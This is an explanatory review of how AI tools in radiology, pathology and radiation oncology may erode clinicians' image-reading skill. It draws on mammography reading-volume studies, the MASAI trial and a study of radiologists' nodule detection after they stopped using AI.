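# Keeping diagnostic skill when AI shares the work in radiology, pathology and radiation oncology

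## The work, the AI tools and the skills at stake

Radiology, pathology and radiation oncology are medical specialties that work mainly from images. Radiologists interpret X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. Pathologists examine tissue and cells, traditionally through a microscope. Radiation oncologists treat cancer with radiation, using scans of the patient to plan the treatment. Over the past decade, developers have trained artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do parts of all three jobs. Most of these systems are neural networks, which learn visual patterns from large collections of examples. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

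In routine clinical work, a clinician still signs the result and so has to check what the software has marked, measured, drawn or written. Checking well takes much of the same skill as doing the work without software, and clinicians have always learned that skill by doing the work. When software takes over the work, they lose that practice.

### One case in each specialty

When a doctor suspects that a breathless patient has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, a technologist injects contrast dye and takes a CT scan, which joins a queue called the worklist. The radiologist reads the doctor's request, opens any earlier scans, and scrolls through hundreds of cross-sections, following the bright arteries outward and looking for the dark gaps that a clot leaves. She also has to look at everything else in the scan (the lungs, heart, bones and top of the liver), because the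 patient may be breathless for another reason. She takes any measurements she needs, compares them with the earlier scans, and dictates a report that answers the doctor's question.

The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes how software can now be used at each of these steps. Before anyone looks at the scans, AI triage uses a score to decide which cases people read, in what order, or how many readers see them. At one hospital that reordered its worklist this way, the mean time to a report for scans showing an embolism fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. While the radiologist reads, other tools mark suspected lesions, take measurements and line up old scans against new ones. Vision–language models, which take in images and produce text, can draft the report, though early ones produced acceptable drafts only under constrained conditions.

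Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and software can stand in for one of them. In a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, a second person read a mammogram only when the software disagreed with the first reader, which cut the number of second human readings by up to 87%. A reduction of that size would save a lot of labour, but it would also give readers far fewer mammograms to practise on.

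A pathologist's case might be a prostate biopsy. Laboratory staff preserve the tissue, cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them. The pathologist scans each slide at low magnification and zooms in where the glands look wrong. He decides whether the tissue is cancerous or has a harmless condition that resembles cancer. If it is cancer, he grades it from the arrangement of the glands and estimates how much of the tissue it occupies. He may order extra stains if he is unsure. Software can highlight suspicious areas, propose a grade, count cells or move the cases most likely to be cancer to the front of the queue. It can do this only after the laboratory has scanned its glass slides into digital images, which is a real hurdle. The IBMS, the UK professional body for biomedical scientists, cites a comparison of 400 cases in which reading on screen could be quicker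 than using a microscope, given a stable network, integrated laboratory software and two displays per reader.

The radiation oncologist's work begins after the diagnosis. A patient with throat cancer lies in the treatment position for a planning scan, and the oncologist outlines the visible tumour on one slice after another. She then widens the outline to include tissue where cancer cells have probably spread without showing on the scan, and a further margin allows for movement and small positioning errors. She or a colleague also outlines the organs to spare, such as the spinal cord and the salivary glands. This outlining is called contouring. The oncologist prescribes a dose for the target and limits for the organs, a planner arranges the beams to come close to satisfying both, and the oncologist judges whether the compromise is acceptable. Auto-contouring software now produces the outlines,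 and other software proposes the dose plan. If a contour leaves out part of the target and nobody notices, the machine repeats the error at every session for weeks.

Figures for how many clinicians use these tools are patchy. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* cites a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 185 of 690 respondents, about 27%, had used AI for diagnosis. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* reports that two years later, 36.2% of 232 radiologists in Lombardy said they used it daily, 38.8% said they did not and 25.0% were uncertain. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not establish a trend. AI use appears more common in radiation oncology. In a 2025 US survey, *Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, 68 of 80 respondents (85%) used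 AI, mainly for auto-contouring. But the organisers recruited through professional meetings and mailing lists, which they say probably attracted more enthusiastic practitioners. Comparable figures for pathology are harder to find. The number of cleared devices is no substitute because it does not show how many departments use them.

### Five skills that AI affects differently

"Reading a scan" bundles together several abilities, and a given tool may relieve the clinician of one while leaving the others alone.

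Searching means moving the eyes over the image so as not to miss anything important. Even experts tend to miss further abnormalities after finding one, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. *Implementation of AI in radiology* gives this as a reason for AI support. Recognising means telling, for example, whether a grey dot is a lung nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on. Judging what a finding means depends on the patient as well as the image, since the same nodule calls for different advice in a 70-year-old lifelong smoker and a 20-year-old student with a fever. Drawing a boundary is the central skill of contouring and also matters when measuring a tumour to see whether treatment is working.

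Noticing that an AI output is wrong takes all of these skills and some knowledge of the software. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that errs on 30% of scans when the patient has moved in the scanner. A radiologist who knows that will look harder at blurred images. If the software marks a harmless shadow, the radiologist may only need to recognize it as harmless, but if the software misses a bleed, only her own search will find it. So a tool that marks lesions tends to relieve clinicians of searching, the skill they need most when it misses a lesion.

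### How to count right and wrong readings

Most of the evidence on these skills consists of a few accuracy measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader reports as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears. Prevalence is the share of everyone examined who has the disease. The decision threshold is how much evidence a reader needs before reporting a finding, and it can shift without any change in skill. For example, a radiologist who has just missed a cancer may call back more women the following week.

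The invented numbers below follow one reader through 10,000 examinations in three situations.

| Situation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased people found | Diseased people missed | False alarms | Positive reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 1%, usual threshold | 80% | 95% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Prevalence 1%, lower threshold | 90% | 88% | 90 | 10 | 1,188 | 7% |
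| Prevalence 20%, usual threshold | 80% | 95% | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold finds ten more people with the disease but produces 693 more false alarms. If the same reader, using the same threshold, moves to a clinic where one patient in five has the disease, the share of positive reports that are correct rises from 14% to 80%. The same arithmetic applies to software, so most positive reports from a fairly accurate tool are still false alarms when it is used to find something rare.

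The detection rate, the share of examined patients in whom a clinician finds something, is a poor measure of skill. It can fall because the clinician has become less skilled, has become more cautious about reporting findings, or has seen healthier patients. Sensitivity and specificity together are more informative. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* summarises a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI examinations in which AI assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. If the readers had only become more or less willing to report cancer, one measure would have risen and the other fallen, so they were distinguishing cancer from non-cancer slightly better with AI. These figures do not show how well the same readers would perform a year later without it.

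### Deskilling, never-skilling, mis-skilling and automation bias

Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol present three of these terms together in a short *Lancet* article, *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025). *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for physicians who teach, defines the same three terms and automation bias.

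Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill because a machine has taken over the work that exercised it. This could plausibly happen in pathology. If AI signs off the simple slides, the pathologist's case mix (the proportions of normal, abnormal, easy and hard cases she sees) shifts towards difficult cases, and she may lose her familiarity with ordinary ones. In pathology, this is still a prediction. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from colonoscopy in Poland, where doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after their centres had introduced it than before.

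Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work from the start. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers (who perform ultrasound scans), describes a trainee who learns to measure only with AI and so never learns to recognize when its measurements are wrong. According to the review, there is no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

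Mis-skilling is learning wrong habits or beliefs from faulty AI outputs. For example, if auto-contouring software regularly ends the target contour one slice too early, a resident who corrects its outlines every day may come to regard the shorter contour as normal. Experienced clinicians are also at risk. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may know very little about a particular rare presentation, and when she sees one, she can pick up the software's mistakes as easily as a student.

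Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, including overlooking what it failed to mark. Some writers call the overlooking "automation complacency" instead. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a mammography experiment in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong.

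### Bainbridge's argument

The problem is older than medical AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described it in chemical plants, power stations and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She started from the two jobs left for a human operator once a plant is automated, which are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent enough time only watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge also depends on use, because people easily recall what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching does not replace this experience. Operators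 have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge was just as doubtful that operators could monitor automated systems well. Even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Owners also ask operators to judge whether a machine is doing its job well, even though they installed it because it does that job better than the operators. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also reported a concern that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience.

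Not all of this carries over to a reading room. Bainbridge was reasoning from earlier research and industrial experience, and some of her argument concerns the timing of physical control actions, which has little to do with reading a mammogram. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operator, a radiologist has the whole scan in front of her, can usually take a few more minutes over it, and can redo the entire task. Bainbridge's "impossible task" is also more feasible when people and software make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%. He expected the radiologists to find some of the 5% that the tool misses.

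Medicine is worse off in another respect, because image-reading software seldom shows that it has failed. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" so that the operator knows when to step in. But when image-reading software misses a brain bleed, the screen looks the same as when there is no bleed, and the radiologist gets no signal to take over. By Kottler's rule of thumb, if a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 results from a tool that is right 95% of the time, at least four of the accepted results are wrong.

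### A wrong answer today and a lost ability

A radiologist who follows a false AI mark makes a bad decision through automation bias, but she may still be able to read the same scan correctly with the software off. Deskilling means that her unaided performance (how well she does the task with no AI output available) has dropped below its earlier level. This could happen even if the software never erred, and nobody would find out until it was unavailable. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers only need to show people some wrong outputs. To demonstrate deskilling, they have to switch the AI off and compare the result with an earlier measurement, or with similar clinicians who never had the AI.

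Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, found that some papers treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others treat it as a consequence. Each probably worsens the other. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, distinguishes between skills that weaken from disuse and judgement that faulty advice distorts. That seems the right way to sort the evidence too, because writers on deskilling often mix the two.

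*AI in medicine* (Heudel and colleagues, 2026), published in *ESMO Real World Data and Digital Oncology*, reviewed work up to August 2025 and concluded that evidence of deskilling is scarce but consistent across specialties. Its abstract cites four findings. One is the colonoscopy result, which concerns performance without AI, although the abstract calls the study a randomised trial when it was observational. Another is an experiment in which wrong AI prompts led 27 breast radiologists to recall up to 12% more healthy women. In a set of web-based pathology tasks, over 30% of participants abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong AI suggestion under time pressure. Both of these findings show automation bias, but neither shows that anyone's ability had declined. The fourth is the collapse in the number of cervical slides that UK laboratories read after the screening programme changed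 its first test, which reduced practice but had nothing to do with AI. The findings are consistent in that all are worrying, but only the colonoscopy study bears directly on deskilling by AI, and it comes from outside the three specialties.

Natali and colleagues cover more ground and are more cautious about what they found. They use the term "upskilling inhibition" for roughly what others call never-skilling, and they combined a systematic search, which ended with 22 papers, with a looser reading of 62. From the 22 they drew up 17 separate concerns, ranging from poorer diagnostic accuracy to worse communication with patients. Six of those papers were interview studies, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Three of the 22 dealt specifically with radiology and one with pathology. The review is therefore useful for learning what clinicians and scholars fear, but not for judging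 how often it happens. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling is still lacking. One interviewee whose views they report offered the testable idea that expertise grows more with the number and difficulty of cases a clinician handles than with years in the job. If that is right, AI tools that lighten clinicians' caseloads would also slow their learning.

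## How image-reading skill is built and how it fades

Research on how radiologists learn to read images gives some support to the interviewee's idea that cases matter more than years. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes one experiment in which a first-year resident found more lung nodules on CT than a specialist in chest imaging, and another that found no difference among radiologists with 3 to 15 years of experience. The paper concludes that expertise requires experience but that experience does not guarantee it. Expertise more likely comes from repeated practice at a particular task with quick, accurate feedback, and AI can change both the practice and the feedback.

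### How a reader learns to see

Image-reading skill is built through what psychologists call perceptual learning, in which practice lets people pick up information from a sight or sound that they could not pick up before. In a typical laboratory task, volunteers practise judging the slant of small lines until they can tell apart patterns that looked identical at the start, which can take tens of thousands of trials. Looking alone is often not enough. Volunteers learn more when they attend to the relevant feature and their correct answers are reinforced. The gain can also be limited to the kind of image practised. Radiologists, for example, did no better than lay people at finding Waldo in the crowd scenes of the *Where's Waldo* children's books.

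For a radiologist, each case is a learning trial. A beginner looking for a lung nodule spends time on the heart, which is conspicuous but irrelevant. After reading enough chest X-rays, she knows in detail what to expect of a normal chest, including the many harmless variations, and her eyes go to whatever differs from that. She therefore learns from normal examinations too, even though she finds nothing abnormal in them.

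Experienced readers form an overall impression of an image very quickly. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites an experiment in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities on X-rays shown for a fifth of a second, too short for a deliberate search. In another experiment, radiologists' eyes landed on two-thirds of the cancers in a set of mammograms within the first second. Experienced readers may sense that something is wrong before they know where it is, according to *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*. Waite and colleagues describe a test of this in which researchers turned mammograms upside down. Residents did no worse, but experienced radiologists got worse at detecting abnormalities, and the decline was larger in those with more years of experience. What the experienced readers had learned about the whole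 image apparently helped only when it was the right way up.

Researchers disagree about how much the first glimpse helps. In one experiment, consultant radiologists and psychology students searched chest X-rays through a small moving window after seeing either a quarter-second preview of the X-ray or a meaningless pattern. The consultants found more nodules than the students, but they did just as well without the preview. A CT scan also has no single image to take in at a glance, so the theory is at best incomplete for much of modern radiology.

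After forming a first impression, radiologists search the image. Those looking for nodules on chest CT tend either to search each slice widely before moving on, or to keep their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices. In one study, the fast scrollers found 60% of the nodules and the others found 48%. The scrollers were also more experienced, which could explain the gap, but a later study found that residents improved more when they learned the scrolling method. However, students who learned to inspect a chest X-ray in a fixed order covered more of the image but were no more accurate.

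Judgement takes longer to develop than eye movements. In a study of collapsed lungs, senior trainees moved their eyes much as consultants did but were still less accurate. Dutch radiology residents, who take a national progress test twice a year, gained about 17 percentage points on image questions in their first year. The gain then halved each year, to 2 points at the end of training. Waite and colleagues interpret this as a sign that perceptual skill levels off early, while many errors remain. If they are right, reading fewer cases should harm a first-year resident's skill much more than a consultant's.

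In breast screening, radiologists get better feedback on false alarms than on misses. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman can learn from follow-up tests within weeks that she didn't have cancer. A radiologist who misses a cancer may find out a year or two later, when the woman notices a lump, or may never find out. Practice should therefore teach radiologists more about avoiding false alarms than about avoiding misses, and studies of reading volume mostly suggest that it does.

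Most of these experiments used chest images or mammograms. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* lists pathology and radiation oncology among the specialties that also depend on reading images, but the figures may not apply to those two fields.

### Reading volume and accuracy in mammography

Screening programmes count how many mammograms each person reads and later learn which women had cancer, so the evidence on reading volume is unusually good. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) covers 759 readers in England who examined 6.1 million women's mammograms between 2014 and 2017. Readers who saw 2,000 cases a year recalled 5.8% of women for further tests, compared with 5.3% at 5,000 cases and 4.5% at 10,000. The busier readers recalled fewer healthy women but found about as many cancers, at 7.6 or 7.7 per 1,000 women.

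Higher-volume readers may also have missed fewer cancers. The second reader caught a cancer that the first had missed in 0.97 of every 1,000 cases when the first reader read 2,000 cases a year, compared with 0.46 when the first reader read 15,000. The researchers were wary of this result because it depends on which readers are paired and how each unit settles disagreements.

Norwegian data look similar. *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists. The false-positive rate fell from 5.3% at 100 readings a year to 4% at 4,000, while sensitivity stayed between 87% and 90% up to 10,000 readings a year. Above that, the radiologists found fewer cancers, possibly because they were tired. Solveig Roth Hoff, who led the study,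 thinks experience mainly makes people better at recognizing a normal mammogram.

In the United States, Diana Buist and colleagues examined 783,965 mammograms read by 120 radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammograms more volume means fewer false positives* reports that they were surprised to see no clear association between the number of mammograms a radiologist read and sensitivity. Higher-volume readers again had fewer false positives. Imaging Technology News quotes Buist as saying that radiologists who read very few diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a symptom or a suspicious screening result, performed worse even if they read many screening mammograms.

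All these readers saw different patients, which might account for some of the differences. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, which avoids that problem. Those who read mammograms routinely had a specificity of 66%, against 56% for those who did not, while sensitivity was almost identical (85% and 84%). But *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* lists some studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity, others that found a positive link, and one that found a curved relationship.

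A more serious limitation for anyone worried about AI is that these studies compare people who read a lot with people who read less, rather than following individual readers whose volume drops. Somebody who goes from 5,000 mammograms a year to 2,800 may keep most of the skill she built at the higher volume. The English researchers also had no data on years of experience, and they point out that units may give more work to readers who are already accurate.

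Countries set very different minimums for the number of mammograms a reader interprets. US federal regulations (eCFR) require 960 over 24 months, or 480 a year. England's minimum is 5,000 a year, more than ten times as many. The April 2024 version of England's *Breast screening* guidance specified that at least 4,000 of these should be screening cases and that the person should be the first reader for 1,500. The first-reader figure may be out of date, because the update log of *Breast screening guidance for image reading* (2023) shows that officials changed it before late September 2024. The overall minimum of 5,000 still stood in May 2026, according to *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*. Most Canadian provinces use 1,000, although the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* states that a minimum of 3,000 has the biggest effect on accuracy. *A survey by the European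 Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences* reports that a European guideline group suggested a range of 3,500 to 11,000.

None of these numbers is a threshold below which skill collapses. The English figure began as expert opinion, and 42% of the readers in the English study fell short of it before AI took over any of their work.

### What happens when people stop practising

The standard review of skill decay, Winfred Arthur and colleagues' *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), comes from outside medicine. It pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a task and then stopped using it. Performance hardly changed within the first day, but after more than a year without practice it had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. That drop would take an average performer to about the 8th percentile of the freshly trained group. Skill faded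 faster on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and faster on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

Reading a scan is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so the direction of the finding is worrying. The size of the effect probably does not apply to consultants who use AI, because they have usually practised for years beyond basic competence and AI is more likely to reduce their practice than to end it. The finding is more relevant to a clinician who returns from a long absence, or one whose software has completely taken over a task such as measuring nodules.

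Airline pilots are a better match for people who supervise a machine every day. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use, grading their flying and asking what they were thinking about. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Performance on these tasks was related to how much the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

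The study of pilots suggests that doctors may lose skill at weighing up unusual cases and noticing software faults. It seems to give weaker grounds for expecting their recognition of familiar lesions to last, as hand-flying does. A pilot scans a few instruments in fixed places and immediately sees the effect of his actions, whereas a radiologist searches for something that may not be there and often never learns that she missed it. The study was also small and had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much anyone had declined. Its finding about wandering minds may be the most useful for medicine, since it suggests that a supervisor who keeps working through the problem could preserve more skill than one who waits for an alert.

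In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automated flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for instance when workload is low. Casner's results, published the following year, imply that this advice is incomplete, because a pilot who flies by hand while the computer still navigates is practising the skill that lasts best. A radiologist who hides the AI marks but keeps the automated measurements and the draft report may have the same problem.

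### Fewer readings

AI can change how many cases a clinician reads, the case mix, how she searches images and the feedback she gets. The number of cases is the easiest to measure, and the best figures come from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

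The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. It had 338 cancers detected, against 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives. In the final results, summarised by HealthDay (2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

Suppose 40 radiologists screen 100,000 women a year, of whom 6 in every 1,000 have cancer. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, so each radiologist reads 5,000 a year. If the programme adopts AI, cuts its readings by 44% and keeps the same staff, each reads 2,800. If AI triage instead cleared two-thirds of the women with no human reading, and two radiologists read each remaining mammogram, each radiologist would read about 1,667.

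| Arrangement | Readings per radiologist per year | Of women with cancer | Of women without cancer | Women with cancer per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read everything | 5,000 | 30 | 4,970 | 6 |
| 44% fewer readings | 2,800 | 15 to 30 | 2,770 to 2,785 | 5 to 11 |
| Software clears two-thirds | 1,667 | almost 30 | about 1,640 | about 18 |

In the middle row, a radiologist sees 30 cancers if the software sends every cancer to two readers and 15 if it sends every cancer to one. The true number should be nearer 30 if the risk scores are reasonably accurate, so the mammograms she no longer reads are mostly normal.

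Radiologists also lose less practice than the 44% cut suggests, because nearly all the readings that disappear are second readings, and in many English centres the second reader can see what the first one decided. One person still reads every mammogram, so each radiologist remains the first reader for 2,500 women a year. Under the stricter triage, that number would fall to about 830.

If the English association between volume and recall were causal, going from 5,000 readings to 2,800 would raise a reader's recall rate from 5.3% to about 5.7%, a modest but real harm of four more women recalled per 1,000. Fewer readings also make it harder to tell whether a reader is still good at the job. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist needs about 2,770 screening mammograms a year before anyone can be confident that she is performing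 adequately. A radiologist reading 2,800 a year would just meet that threshold, but one reading 1,667 would not.

This depends on staffing. The programme could instead keep 22 radiologists at about 5,000 readings each and move the other 18 to different work. Those who stay would maintain their reading volume, but the programme would have fewer radiologists to call on if the software failed.

MASAI cannot show how the lower volume affects readers in the long run. Eleven of its 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they regularly did ordinary double reading throughout the trial. A clinic that switched entirely to reading with AI would lose the protection of that regular practice.

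### A different mix of cases

At Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested the stricter kind of triage on 31,301 women. Software assessed the low-risk mammograms as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists read about a third of the examinations. Their workload fell by 63.6%, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto describes that increase as within the study's limit for noninferiority (no worse by more than an agreed margin), but according to the study's abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer reproduces, it was not.

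Every recall had to come from the third of examinations that people still read, so the radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose images they saw, compared with about 5% under ordinary double reading.

The last row of the table starts from a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, or 60 among 10,000. If software removes two-thirds of the women and almost none of the cancers, nearly 60 cancers remain among 3,333 women, or about 18 per 1,000. The reader then sees about 55 women without cancer for each woman with it, instead of 166.

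People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. Some of the gap may arise because people behave differently when no patient depends on the answer. But other experiments also support the prevalence effect. In one described by Waite and colleagues, researchers told readers how many abnormal X-rays to expect, and those who expected more looked longer and at more places.

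Much of the effect is a shift in readers' decision threshold. When cancer is rare, readers want stronger evidence before they report it, and they may also stop searching sooner. Readers whose lists have three times as much cancer should miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms, even if their skill has not changed. The Córdoba results fit that pattern, although the AI support could also have produced them.

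The MASAI researchers used the prevalence effect deliberately. They showed radiologists the risk scores to make them slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high ones. The risk is that a low-scoring mammogram has only one reader, who expects to find nothing. The trial's overall results are reassuring, but they don't measure this risk separately. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, is running the same software on the control group's mammograms to see whether the scores reduced false positives in low-risk cases and misses in high-risk ones. She described the plan to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, an article whose headline states the opposite of the trial's result.

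It is harder to say how the new mix affects skill. If Hoff is right that experience teaches people to recognize normal mammograms, then triage takes away the material they learn from. It removes the easiest normals first, so a reader may lose her sense of how varied an ordinary healthy breast can be. On the other hand, the normals that remain are the confusing ones, which could teach her more per case, and Buist's finding about diagnostic work suggests that reading only routine screening mammograms is not ideal either. If the software fails, the reader would return to a list where cancer is a third as common as in the triaged one. Her threshold would still suit the triaged list, so she would probably recall too many women until she readjusted.

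### Search habits and feedback

Software that marks lesions could weaken readers' habit of searching, even if they read as many cases as before. Eye-tracking studies have begun to measure where readers look when marks are present. The effect should depend on when the marks appear. In MASAI, radiologists had instructions to finish reading a case before turning the marks on, so they still had to search for themselves, although they could see the risk score throughout.

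That arrangement also gave radiologists a new kind of feedback, because within seconds of forming an opinion they could see whether the software's reading matched it. Perceptual learning works best with quick feedback, so this could be valuable, particularly for small cancers they would not otherwise have known they had missed. But the software can be wrong, and a radiologist who treats its reading as if it were a biopsy result risks mis-skilling.

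The MASAI team suspects that the radiologists did learn something during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than standard reading, and across the whole trial it found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the software, and perhaps trusting it more as follow-up tests confirmed cancers in women they had recalled. Those tests covered only recalled women, so a radiologist got no immediate correction when she and the software both missed a cancer, and the software's agreement may have made her more confident.

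## What happens to unaided performance when AI is withdrawn

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only published radiology study to compare the same people's unaided readings before and after a long period of AI use. Its participants were three senior radiologists.

### Three radiologists and 980 chest scans

The three radiologists had reported 980 chest CT examinations before they used AI on chest scans. They then used AI software to find lung nodules in their routine work for about 26 months, and stopped using it for the study. Each reread the scans he or she had signed, from the images alone. They read the same scans again after three more months without the software.

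In the original reports, 370 of the 980 scans (37.8%) had at least one nodule. When the radiologists reread the scans just after they stopped using AI, they reported a nodule in 260 (26.5%). Three months later, they reported one in 423 (43.2%). Nodules 5 mm or less across accounted for most of the difference.

At face value, the radiologists' detection fell by almost a third after they had relied on software for two years, then recovered within three months. A different case mix cannot explain the change, because the same people read the same scans each time. Wu and colleagues warn of a "potential vulnerability window" when the software goes down or a department changes its systems.

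The study's biggest gap is that it has no independent reference standard, such as a panel of experts or later scans, to establish which scans really contained nodules. A radiologist who recorded a 4 mm nodule in the original report and nothing two years later may have missed it the second time, been wrong the first time, or seen the spot again and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. The rise to 43.2% is just as ambiguous, because it could reflect real nodules or false alarms. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe changes in reporting, not in sensitivity or specificity.

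The first reading also took place under different conditions from the other two. It was clinical work, with a patient waiting for the result and usually a request form to read, while the rereadings were for research. Radiologists may try less hard when no patient depends on the answer, which could explain some of the drop. It could not explain the recovery, since both rereadings took place under the same conditions. But by the last reading, the radiologists had seen the scans three months earlier and had some practice at the research task, which could have improved their performance. To rule out these effects, the study needed a comparison group of radiologists who had never used AI and who reread their own old scans on the same schedule.

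Finally, the study included only three radiologists. The estimated odds of reporting a nodule were about 40% lower at the first rereading than in the original reports, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 33% to 47%. The interval is narrow because the analysis covered 980 scans, but it gives little indication of how other radiologists would have performed.

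### How a threshold shift could produce the same numbers

The rate at the last reading was higher than the rate before AI. If the radiologists had lost a skill and then regained it, their rate should have returned to about its original level, unless using the software had helped them learn to see small nodules. A change in their decision threshold would explain both the drop and the later rise above that level.

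Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, makes this precise. In the model, every scan gives the reader some amount of evidence that a nodule is present. Scans without a nodule give values scattered in a bell curve around 0, and scans with one give values scattered around a higher number. The distance between the two averages, in units of the curves' standard deviation, is the reader's discriminability, written d′. It measures skill. The reader reports a nodule whenever the evidence exceeds her threshold, c. If p is the share of scans that contain a nodule, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

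share of scans reported = p × Φ(d′ − c) + (1 − p) × Φ(−c)

Suppose 30% of scans contain a nodule, d′ is 2 and the threshold is 1. The reader then reports a nodule in 84% of the scans that have one and 16% of those that don't, or about 36% of all scans. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such scans when one thing changes at a time. All the values are assumptions, since nobody knows the true ones for Wu's radiologists.

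| What changes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans reported as having a nodule | Nodule scans missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 84% | 36% | 48 | 111 |
| Threshold rises to 1.5 | 69% | 93% | 25% | 93 | 47 |
| Threshold falls to 0.75 | 89% | 77% | 43% | 32 | 159 |
| Discriminability falls to 1 | 50% | 84% | 26% | 150 | 111 |
| Reader barely searches 30% of scans and reports nothing on them | 59% | 89% | 25% | 123 | 78 |

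If the reader's skill stays the same, raising her threshold lowers the reported rate from 36% to 25%, and then lowering the threshold raises the rate to 43%, close to what Wu and colleagues observed. The rate also falls to about a quarter if her discriminability is halved, or if her effort lapses and she sees as well as ever but doesn't search every scan properly. The difference matters to patients because the number of missed nodules ranges from 93 to 150.

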